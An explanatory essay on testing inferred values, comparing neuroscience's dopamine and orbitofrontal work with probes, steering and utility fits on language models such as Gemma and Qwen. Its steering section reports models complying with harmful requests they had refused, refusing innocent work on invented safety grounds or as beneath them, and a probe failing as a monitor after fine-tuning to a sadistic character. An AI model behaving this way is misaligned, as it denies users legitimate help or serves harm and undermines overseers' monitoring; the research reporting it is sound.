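# What neuroscience's checks of inferred rewards against brain signals suggest for testing AI reward models and policies

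## Inferring rewards from behaviour and looking for them inside

Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists often infer what a person or an animal values from the choices it makes. Some of them then look for brain activity that rises and falls with the inferred quantity, because they think a match makes the inference more believable. Researchers can try the same on an artificial intelligence (AI) system by working out a reward function or a set of preferences that would explain its behaviour, then searching inside the network for something that corresponds. The aim is a value attribution, the claim that a system has a particular reward function or set of preferences. Neuroscientists have about thirty years of experience with this check, including one celebrated success whose meaning has long been debated.

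### Reward, value and prediction error

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The value of a state or action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, so a strong position in the middle of a chess game has a high value even though it earns no reward yet. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

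A prediction error is the reward the agent has just received, plus the value of the state it has reached, minus the value it had expected. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write it as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where r(t) is the reward at time t and V(t) is the agent's current estimate of value. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies two steps away is worth 0.81 now.

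Suppose a light comes on at times a monkey cannot predict, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. To keep the arithmetic simple, set γ to 1.

| Moment | Reward received | Value of the new state | Value expected | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before any training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
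| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With training, the error moves from the juice to the light because the agent corrects its estimate by adding a fraction of each error, set by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.5, the errors at the juice over the first four trials are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. At a rate of 0.1, they are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73.

### Working backwards from choices

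Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used Google Maps data from 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, with a model of 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

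The method needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, usually that the chooser maximises expected reward with some randomness. Researchers must also specify what the chooser believes about the consequences of its actions and how steeply it discounts future rewards. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers often assume the beliefs are correct and the discount factor is known. An error in either assumption distorts the inferred reward. For example, if a driver takes the slow coast road because she has never heard of the motorway, the method would wrongly infer that she prefers the coast. Even when every assumption holds, many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well.

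For one-off choices economists have an older and simpler tool. They fit a utility to each option, a number whose only job is to predict, together with the other options' numbers, which option people will take. People do not choose the same way every time, so the usual model adds a random shock to each utility and supposes that the person takes whichever total is highest. If the shocks follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution (and the modeller sets its scale to 1), the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

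P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Someone who picks an apple over an orange 73 times in 100 therefore has a utility for apples about 1 higher than for oranges. Only the gap can be inferred, since utilities of 11 and 10 predict the same choices as 1 and 0. Rawat and Rust show that inverse reinforcement learning, which developed separately from this branch of economics, has arrived at much the same formula for choices that unfold over time.

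The fit assumes that the person weighs the options on a single scale, but it produces utilities even if she doesn't. Suppose she always takes whatever is on the left, and the apple was there 73 times in 100. The fit still gives apples a utility one unit higher than the alternative, and the fitted utilities keep predicting how often she takes an apple as long as apples are on the left equally often.

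That assumption of a single scale also led scientists to look for value inside the brain. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, call it a central axiom of economic models of choice. They reason that if the axiom is true and decisions come from neural computation, one would expect to find an abstract representation of economic value (the worth of any good on a common scale) somewhere in the nervous system. Researchers did find neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, whose firing rate followed the subjective value of the reward on offer, regardless of the task's sensory details.

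### The laboratory procedure

The check begins with behaviour. A researcher writes down a model of how the subject learns and chooses, with a few free parameters such as the learning rate, and finds the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Usually she fits several models and keeps the one that explains the data best. The 2019 guide *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* lists parameter estimation as one of four main uses of such models, along with simulation, model comparison and the inference of latent variables (quantities in the model that can't be observed directly). A good fit doesn't guarantee that the parameters are right. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) fitted common reinforcement-learning models to simulated behaviour that the models described incompletely. The models passed many standard tests of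 fit but still gave biased parameter estimates.

Next, the researcher reruns the fitted model on the same trials and records its hidden quantities on each one. For the monkey with a learning rate of 0.5, these would be 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. She also needs a recording of brain activity over those trials, perhaps from an electrode beside a single neuron or from a scanner that measures blood oxygen across the whole brain.

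She then tests for a match, usually with a regression that checks whether the internal signal, meaning the recorded activity, rises and falls with the model's series. This requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which quantity in the model the signal should track and how. One example is that these cells fire above their resting rate when the prediction error is positive and below it when the error is negative. Such a hypothesis could be wrong even if the model of behaviour is right.

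Any support from a match at this stage is much stronger for the family of models than for particular parameter values. The 2020 primer *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* warns that small changes in parameter values often produce highly correlated series, and so similar results. In the monkey example, even a large change has this effect. Learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1 describe a quick learner and a slow one, yet their two series over the first four trials correlate at 0.97, so activity that matches one will match the other nearly as well.

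The last step is to intervene by stimulating, silencing or destroying the cells and checking whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, did this with a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C with plenty of food, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate with a temperature gradient, tracked them for an hour and inferred a value function from their movements. The function assigned high value to heading for 20°C and to moving along a line of constant temperature. A version that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one that used temperature alone.

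They then repeated the inference on worms that lacked particular neurons. Worms without the ASI neurons, which sense chemicals, showed the same two strategies. The AFD neurons, which sense temperature, were fundamental to the strategy of heading for 20°C. The inference did not use the worms' neural activity, so its support comes from held-out behaviour and lesions. This is good evidence that the AFD neurons matter for the strategy, but little evidence about whether anything in the worm represents value.

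### How dopamine came to be read as a prediction error

The best-known success involves dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain cells release across much of the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea of a prediction error back to Leon Kamin's experiments in the 1960s. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue, and found that the rats learned nothing about the added cue. This effect, called blocking, suggested that animals learn from surprise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned that idea into an equation in 1972, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to events that unfold over time, which gave the prediction error in the formula above.

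Meanwhile Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine cells in monkeys. Before training, the cells fired a short burst when juice arrived. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. When the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment it should have arrived. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between to trigger the drop. Schultz and colleagues saw that these responses matched the four rows of the table. They ran the model on a simulated task, and its prediction error moved from the reward to the earliest cue, just as the cells' firing had. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine cells responded in this way.

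The 1997 work compared the shape of dopamine responses with the shape of prediction errors, without fitting a model to any individual monkey's choices. The experimenters gave the monkeys juice, so they did not have to infer what the monkeys found rewarding. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues found that stimulating dopamine cells in rats with light was enough to undo blocking, so the rats learned about the second cue. Others showed that briefly silencing the cells mimicked a negative prediction error. Some findings do not fit this interpretation, such as dopamine release that ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (2024), Cone, Clopath and Shouval propose a different account of the signal. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the framework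 significantly or to abandon it. The best-known match in the field is therefore still open to reinterpretation, even though interventions support it.

### Reward models and policies

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe how the other terms of reinforcement learning apply to text generation. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token added. Given "The color of the sky", the policy might choose "is", and then "blue".

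Unlike a game, which has a winner, this setting has no built-in reward. Nobody can write down a rule that scores how helpful an answer is, so developers train a network, called a reward model, to score outputs based on human judgements. Usually, people pick the better of two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the network until the gap between its two scores predicts their pick. The formula is the same as for apples and oranges, so a gap of 1 means a predicted chance of about 73 per cent that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the policy to write answers that score well. The reward model is therefore itself inferred from behaviour, namely the choices of the human judges.

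Researchers can attribute values to either the reward model or the policy, and in both cases the attribution can predict behaviour and still be wrong. Suppose people in the training data tended to prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tended to be long. If the reward model learned to reward length, the claim that it rewards thoroughness would still predict its scores well until it was given an answer full of padding.

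A policy may also have no reward function to find. Developers can train a network without any reward, simply to copy what demonstrators did in each situation, a method Sun and van der Schaar describe as behaviour cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning would still return a reward function that fit the copy's behaviour. A policy trained against a reward model may also lack a reward function, because it may have learned habits that happened to score well. The person who always takes the left-hand fruit is a simpler example of the same problem.

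### Looking inside a network

Because behaviour leaves these alternatives open, researchers look inside the network. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose using the methods of neuroscience to study the inner workings of AI systems, then applying what researchers learn to the study of brains. Researchers work with the network's activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input. Recording is difficult in an animal, but in a network researchers can easily save every activation on every input and rerun the same input as often as they like.

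A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations. To look for value, a researcher would record activations at many moments, label each moment with the value that the inferred reward function gives it, fit the probe's weights on part of the data and test them on the rest. Neuroscientists call this decoding. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the quantity, but not that the network uses it.

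Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations while it runs, to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. If v represents value, adding it while the network processes one of two options should make the network choose that option more often. The equivalent in neuroscience is stimulating neurons, as with the light on the rats' dopamine cells.

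Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. The researcher removes part of the network, or sets its activations to zero, and sees what the network can no longer do. Unlike in the worm experiments, she can restore the part afterwards.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations for each input using a few features out of thousands, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. The training penalises bad reconstructions and having many features active at once. Researchers hope that people can interpret each feature, for example as representing apologies or answers that are about to score well. The closest laboratory technique is probably spike sorting, in which software separates the mixed electrical signal from one electrode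 into the firing of individual cells. Once a researcher has a promising feature, she can steer with it or ablate it.

Views differ on what a match between an inferred reward and an internal signal shows. One is that it confirms the inference, because the hidden quantities implied by a badly wrong reward function would be unlikely to appear inside the system. Another is that brains, and perhaps networks, may choose without computing value, so a signal that resembles value can be a by-product of how they choose. A third is that no internal finding can settle what a system values, because reading a signal as value already assumes much of what the finding was supposed to establish.

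## The view that a matching internal signal confirms the inferred values

Researchers who hold this view stress that the inferred values are fitted to choices alone, without using the recordings. If the system computed nothing like these values, it would be an odd coincidence for its activity to rise and fall with them. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the system does compute these values and that they help produce its choices.

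The extra evidence matters because a good fit to behaviour proves little. Utilities fitted to the choices of the person who always takes the left-hand fruit probably would not also predict activity in her brain.

A match between inferred values and brain activity is stronger evidence when it would rarely appear if the brain didn't compute those values. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a monkey computes the value of its juice. She expects to find matching activity 80 per cent of the time if it does and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Finding a match should then raise her confidence from 50 to 89 per cent. But if something that merely accompanies value, such as the monkey's excitement, would produce a match 60 per cent of the time even when the monkey doesn't compute value, her confidence should rise only to 57 per cent. Some experiments make such misleading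 matches much less likely than others do.

### Monkeys, mice and rats

*Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) describes the classic case, in which monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers grape juice to apple will still take the apple if there is enough of it, and the amount at which it switches gives an exchange rate. If it is indifferent between one drop of grape and three of apple, then two drops of grape are worth as much as six of apple. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, some according to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and others signalled only which juice it chose. The firing depended little on which side a juice appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

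The cells that follow chosen value are the best evidence for the view. In the example, such a cell should fire at the same rate for two drops of grape as for six of apple. Those outcomes differ in taste and volume, and we know they are equal in value only from the monkey's choices. Taste, volume and position are unlikely to explain the firing, but excitement might, since a monkey presumably gets equally excited about two things it likes equally. Some neuroscientists, including Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, doubt that these cells represent value at all.

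Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had an easy inference because they set up every choice themselves and needed little more than an exchange rate. Inverse reinforcement learning has to recover a whole reward function from behaviour that nobody arranged as a series of choices. The closest test of that kind uses mice that wander around an arena with no explicit reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used data from *Spontaneous Behaviour Is Structured by Reinforcement Without Explicit Reward* (Markowitz and colleagues, 2023). Markowitz and colleagues filmed the mice with a depth camera and used software to split the film into short recurring movements called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. They also recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine.

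By Wu and colleagues' account, Markowitz and colleagues had given a simulated agent the recorded dopamine as its reward, and the agent learned to string syllables together much as the mice did. Wu and colleagues reasoned that it should also be possible to infer something resembling dopamine from the order of the syllables. They treated each syllable as a state and the next syllable as the action, with ten of each, and inferred a reward for every state-action pair from 159 sequences.

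Dopamine varies even when a mouse makes the same transition twice, so they inferred a spread of rewards for each pair as well as an average. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the observed animal does at least as well, on average, as an imitator trained on that reward. Wu and colleagues make a stricter demand. Whatever total reward one picks as a threshold, the animal should be no more likely than the imitator to fall short of it. The quantity they minimise adds up the violations:

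L = ∫ max(0, F_animal(z) − F_imitator(z)) dz

where F(z) is the probability that the total reward is z or less. They first tried the method on a simulated agent that disliked risk and could walk to a steady reward or a variable one. The agent chose the steady reward in nine of ten runs. From those ten runs the method recovered both the location of the rewards and the fact that one of them varied, which an older Bayesian method missed.

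In the mice, average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at around 0.3, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine (0.3 squared). The relationship is weak but probably not due to chance. If the 100 possible pairs of syllables counted as independent data points, which is a generous assumption, a correlation this large would arise by chance about once in 400 tries. Noise also lowers the measured correlation. If half the variation in each series were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.3.

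Another reason not to expect a high number is that Wu and colleagues compare dopamine with reward, whereas most neuroscientists think dopamine signals a prediction error. If they are right, even a perfectly inferred reward would match dopamine imperfectly. A fairer test would compute prediction errors from the inferred reward and compare those with dopamine.

The correlation doesn't show that mice compute the inferred reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tends to assign high reward to whatever an animal does often, so anything that raises dopamine around common transitions, such as more vigorous movement, could produce the same result. A count of how often a mouse follows one syllable with another would be a useful baseline, but Wu and colleagues compare their method only with other ways of inferring a reward. They got the best results by allowing the inferred rewards to have a skewed distribution,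 which they chose because earlier work had found skewed dopamine signals in rodents. The improvement therefore depends partly on prior knowledge of the signal used to test the rewards. They also describe the skew as leftward when they justify the choice but as mostly rightward when they report the data. They claim only to have found a reward distribution that is compatible with the behaviour under their assumptions, not the one true reward function.

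Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRL*, used an inferred reward as a step in predicting behaviour from neural activity. Their rats pressed a lever, held it for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration in the paw, and earned sugar water if they then let go within 0.6 seconds. The researchers divided each trial into steps of 0.2 seconds and assumed that the log odds of releasing equal the value of releasing minus the value of holding. Under this assumption, a rat that releases 20 per cent of the time at some step values releasing 1.39 less than holding. Working backwards from the end of the trial, they obtained a reward for each action at each step.

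These rewards reproduce each rat's release times perfectly, but this is not evidence for them, because the method can do the same for any pattern of release times. Kalweit and colleagues trained a network to predict the rewards from the firing of 30 neurons in one rat and 33 in another, and used the predicted rewards to work out when the rat would let go in trials the network had not seen. They got the exact step right in 36 per cent of trials for one rat and 44 per cent for the other. A network that predicted actions directly from firing got 21 and 34 per cent right.

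They also simulated the loss of neurons that connect a planning area to the area that executes forelimb movements. Silencing 60 per cent of these cells in the model during the response window made the simulated rats slower to release the lever, but silencing them earlier, while the rats were holding it, made no difference. The researchers then used light to silence the same kind of cell in four other rats and saw the same pattern. Neither of the two decoders that skipped the reward step reproduced this pattern.

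This is decent evidence that reward is a useful intermediate step for prediction, but weaker evidence that the neurons represent reward. Kalweit and colleagues trained their network to output the inferred reward, rather than finding a signal that already matched it. They also recorded from an area that prepares movements, where cells would carry information about an upcoming release whether or not they represent its value.

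### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to language models. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the gift of a kayak, a fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The monkeys drank the juice they chose, but the models' answers had no consequences.

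To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The formula for apples and oranges gives every option the same amount of random noise. Thurstone's version gives each outcome a bell curve of its own, with a mean μ for how much the chooser likes it on average and a variance σ² for how much that varies. The probability of preferring x to y is

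P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose x has a mean utility 1 higher than y. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should pick x 76 per cent of the time. If both have a standard deviation of 2, the figure drops to 64 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance to every outcome. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a subset, concentrating on pairs whose utilities looked close and outcomes that had come up least often.

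Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders, which deals with the fruit-on-the-left problem. When some models had no clear preference, they always answered "A", whichever outcome it stood for. Averaging over the two orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted held-out answers much better. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a model's way of expressing indifference in a forced choice. That's plausible, but the fit would also improve if the habit were a simple bias that the averaging removes.

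The fit could have failed, and it partly did for small models. The fitted utilities predicted held-out preferences, and their accuracy rose steadily with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer as models grew and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest ones. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

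Mazeika and colleagues then gave a model one outcome at a time, recorded its activations and trained linear probes on them to produce the mean and variance for that outcome, using the same preference answers as before. This is harder than the direct fit because a probe has to compute every outcome's number with one set of weights, instead of giving each outcome its own free number. The probes did clearly worse than the direct fit in small models but came close to it in large ones, and they did better in later layers than in early ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the value systems of large models are internal representations as well as patterns in what the models say.

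The rise with scale fits their conclusion, but it would also occur if the models had no preferences in any interesting sense, because larger models represent the meaning of text in more detail. If a probe can tell from the activations that an asteroid impact is a disaster and a kayak is a gift, it has most of the information it needs to predict the answers. So a probe can succeed because the model represents how much it prefers an outcome, or because the model represents facts about the outcome from which anyone could guess the answer. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a system that represents the same facts, and ideally a case where the preference changes while the facts stay the same.

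### A preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran both comparisons. They looked for an evaluative representation, their term for a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A model can represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. To count as evaluative under their definition, a direction in the activations has to predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, respond differently to a task when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and change what the model chooses when used for steering.

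Gilg and colleagues used two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose between tasks and carried out the one they picked, so their preferences are more like the monkeys' than like stated opinions about asteroids. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections of real requests from ChatGPT users, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. Gilg and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

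On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A probe could reach these figures by learning that harmful requests tend to have low utilities and story-writing tasks high ones, so Gilg and colleagues also trained it on 13 of their 14 topics and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. They also trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder processes the task's text but plays no part in the choice. Its probe did worse than the probes on both models, and the gap widened on held-out topics.

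This is a better control than anything Mazeika and colleagues had, though Gilg and colleagues point out that the encoder may itself carry some evaluative information. They trained its probe on the same utilities, and a network that models language well probably learns that people find some things good and others bad.

A more telling test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote replies that fulfilled each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply. They did this first with no special instructions, so that the model took on its default helpful character, which they call the Assistant. They then repeated it with a prompt telling the model to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting.

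| Probe trained on | Score gap as the Assistant | Score gap as the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | Harmless higher by 4.52 | Harmful higher by 1.15 |
| Text encoder | Harmless higher by 3.23 | Harmless higher by 1.01 |

The encoder also processed the persona prompt, so its probe's scores could have flipped too. A prompt that demands lies, for example, does reverse the probe's scores for true and false statements. In the harm test, the scores moved a good part of the way toward a flip but did not cross zero. A prompt for another persona, an AI named Aura that believes it has experiences, narrowed the gap on Gemma without reversing it, so a persona alone doesn't cause the flip.

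The flip is the paper's most striking result, but also one of its more fragile ones. It appeared cleanly only on Gemma at the end of a reply that the researchers had written. On Gemma at the end of the user's message, and on Qwen in both positions, the evil persona shrank the gap towards zero without reversing it. At the end of the user's message, the encoder's probe even separated harmful from harmless requests better than the model's probe did.

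Smaller changes in preference gave steadier results. When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", shifts in the probe's score correlated with shifts in the model's choices at about 0.95 on tasks about the subject, in both models. A probe that only detected that the word "cheese" appeared in both the instruction and the task might do as well, so they also tried conflicts, such as a maths problem about cheese for a model told to love cheese and find maths tedious. The correlations were 0.86 when the prompt mentioned only the subject and 0.88 when it set the subject against the type of task. They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from fascination with a topic to boredom with it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the task on that topic had the largest shift in probe score in the expected direction out of 50 tasks.

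The third condition concerns steering. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, adding the probe's direction (the "preference vector") to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it from those on the other's. At the strongest setting, where the vector was 6 per cent as large as the typical activation, the probability that Gemma chose the favoured task was about 0.99, and about 0.01 with the sign reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one made Gemma avoid it, but adding the vector gave only a small boost, perhaps because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly.

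They tuned the method on 50 pairs and measured the effect on 150 others, some of which shared a task with the first set, and they chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results. An effect this large probably doesn't depend on those choices. Its absence on Qwen is a bigger worry. In a pilot on ten pairs, the largest swing in Qwen's choices across six layers was 0.06, against 0.94 for Gemma, and much stronger steering barely helped. Qwen routes each token through only some of its parts, and other researchers have found that steering with a single direction is weaker on models of this type, which may fully explain the difference. Still, Qwen meets the conditions on prediction and on change but not the one on steering. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, yet the signal does not appear to control Qwen's choices.

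Even on Gemma, the choices do not depend on the vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed that direction from the activations on every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 per cent the same. They think the choice probably draws on many other directions, but acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to tell. When they removed the direction and trained a new probe on what remained, it predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on held-out ones. They therefore claim that an evaluative direction exists, but not that it is the only one.

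Another experiment suggests that Gemma's decision ends up at the end-of-message token. The researchers copied the activations at that token from a run with two tasks in one order into a run with the order reversed, and Gemma switched its answer in 57 per cent of cases. In a smaller set where the same transfer worked about 84 per cent of the time, it still worked 31 per cent of the time when the new prompt contained two completely different tasks. Some of what Gemma stores at that token must therefore amount to "take the one in slot B", whatever slot B holds. Activity late in a decision can match the choice because it already encodes that choice, much like the cells in monkeys that signal only which juice the monkey chose, as opposed to the cells that follow value.

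### Whose preferences the probe tracks

A language model can switch characters within a sentence, and its preferences switch too, whereas a monkey's exchange rate between juices may drift from day to day but still belongs to the same monkey. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for the Assistant and six personas: an evil persona, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. The correlation between the evil persona's utilities and the Assistant's was −0.146.

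They then applied the probe trained only on the Assistant to Gemma's activations while it played each of the other personas. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its scores for the evil persona should have correlated with that persona's utilities at about −0.146, but the actual correlation was +0.243. For all 42 ways of training on one persona and testing on another, the probe did better than the resemblance between the two personas would predict. Steering with the Assistant's vector also changed the personas' choices, raising the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. So when Gemma plays different characters, it seems to reuse some of the machinery that represents which task the current character would pick.

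This result is easy to overstate, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Gilg and colleagues also found that, across the 30 persona pairs that exclude the Assistant, the transferred scores correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona Gemma was playing and at 0.67 with those of the persona that supplied the training data. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would therefore tend to reflect the mathematician's utilities more than the slacker's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, so some of this bias comes from narrow training.

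Gilg and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that the vector has little to do with preference and just makes Gemma follow its instructions more closely, including that applying the vector to a harmless task makes the evil persona choose that task, against its prompt, and that they trained the probe on the Assistant, which had no persona prompt to follow. They concede that the vector might still make a task more salient without making it more attractive.

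Steering also changed Gemma's behaviour outside the choice experiments. Adding the vector made the evil persona more evil in open-ended conversation, while the Assistant stayed as mild as before but complied with 65 per cent of harmful requests that it had always refused. Subtracting the vector made Gemma refuse innocent requests on invented safety grounds. Strong positive steering sometimes made it turn down work as beneath it. A signal that encoded only how much Gemma likes a task would not obviously have all these effects. Confidence or general willingness might explain them as well as liking does, and either would also predict choices between tasks.

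Some people suspect that a language model has a fixed character beneath its personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for one in Gemma by checking whether the probes' errors leaned towards the Assistant's preferences whatever persona Gemma was playing. The errors leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences than the Assistant's, and about as much towards Aura's and the strategist's. So the utilities fitted to a model with no special prompt describe the Assistant. A matching signal supports the claim that Gemma represents those preferences while it plays the Assistant, but gives much less support to claims about Gemma in general.

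A probe that matches a model's inferred utilities can stop working when training changes the model's character. Gilg and colleagues applied a probe from the original model to eleven small models based on Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned to a different personality, and still got positive results. But the transfer failed when they fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples until it behaved as a sadist. The Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated with the Assistant's at 0.05. Each probe worked on the character it was trained on, at 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. A probe that matched the utilities fitted to the original Qwen would therefore not have been a useful monitor of what the fine-tuned model preferred.

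## The view that choices may not rest on any internal value

Researchers who search for a value signal usually assume that one exists. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, think this assumption needs testing. They argue that the brain may be able to assign a numerical value to an orange without doing so in most of its choices.

Proponents of this view doubt that the brain compares options by first working out an economic value for each, a number on a scale that covers rest and effort as well as goods. They leave value in the reinforcement-learning sense out of their argument, and they accept that people often choose *as if* consulting such numbers. The economist Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had mastered geometry when he may know none. Economists have mostly not asked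 whether the brain computes these values, while neuroscientists have looked for them there.

### Choosing without a common scale

People can choose between an orange and a car without assigning a value to either. A thirsty person takes the orange, and someone who needs to get across town takes the car. When the choice is less obvious, people often use shortcuts called heuristics. Suppose a woman looking for a flat always takes the cheaper of two, unless the rents are within £100 of each other, in which case she takes the larger. Flat A costs £900 and has 40 square metres, B costs £980 and has 50, and C costs £1,060 and has 60. She prefers B to A and C to B, but she prefers A to C because their rents differ by £160.

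No set of three utilities can reproduce these choices, but the fitting formula still returns numbers. Each flat wins one of its two comparisons, so the formula gives all three the same utility and predicts 50/50 odds for every pair, even though her choices are perfectly predictable. If the rents differed more, her rule would rarely produce a cycle, and fitted utilities would predict her choices well. Those utilities would mostly track rent, so a researcher who found brain cells whose activity tracked rent would appear to have found a value signal.

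Hayden and Niv point to a heuristic of this type, the priority heuristic, which explains several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles. In laboratory studies that let people decide what to look at, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next. Someone working out the value of each option would instead finish with one option before starting another. Honeybees choose a new nest site without any bee computing a site's overall worth. A scout checks three or four of about twenty relevant features, judges them poorly and signals a rough quality to the swarm. This signal correlates weakly with the site's overall worth. Sites then compete for followers until one wins.

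The monkeys that traded grape juice for apple are harder to explain this way. A chooser that looked at one attribute at a time would always take the grape or always take the larger amount. A steady exchange rate of one drop to three means the animal weighs flavour against quantity, which seems to need a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa (2011), in *Neurobiology of Economic Choice*, bases his model of choice on combining attributes in this way.

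But the scale might cover only drinks. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, propose that people compare things by a "covering value" that suits the occasion, with no universal scale above it. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates, one with a better citation record (62 against 40 on a standard index) and the other with better teaching ratings (7 out of 10 against 4). The committee can rank them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown think it has no way to determine how many citation points make up for a teaching point. A monkey with a scale only for drinks would produce every result in the juice experiments, so those results are good evidence for local scales but weak evidence for a universal one.

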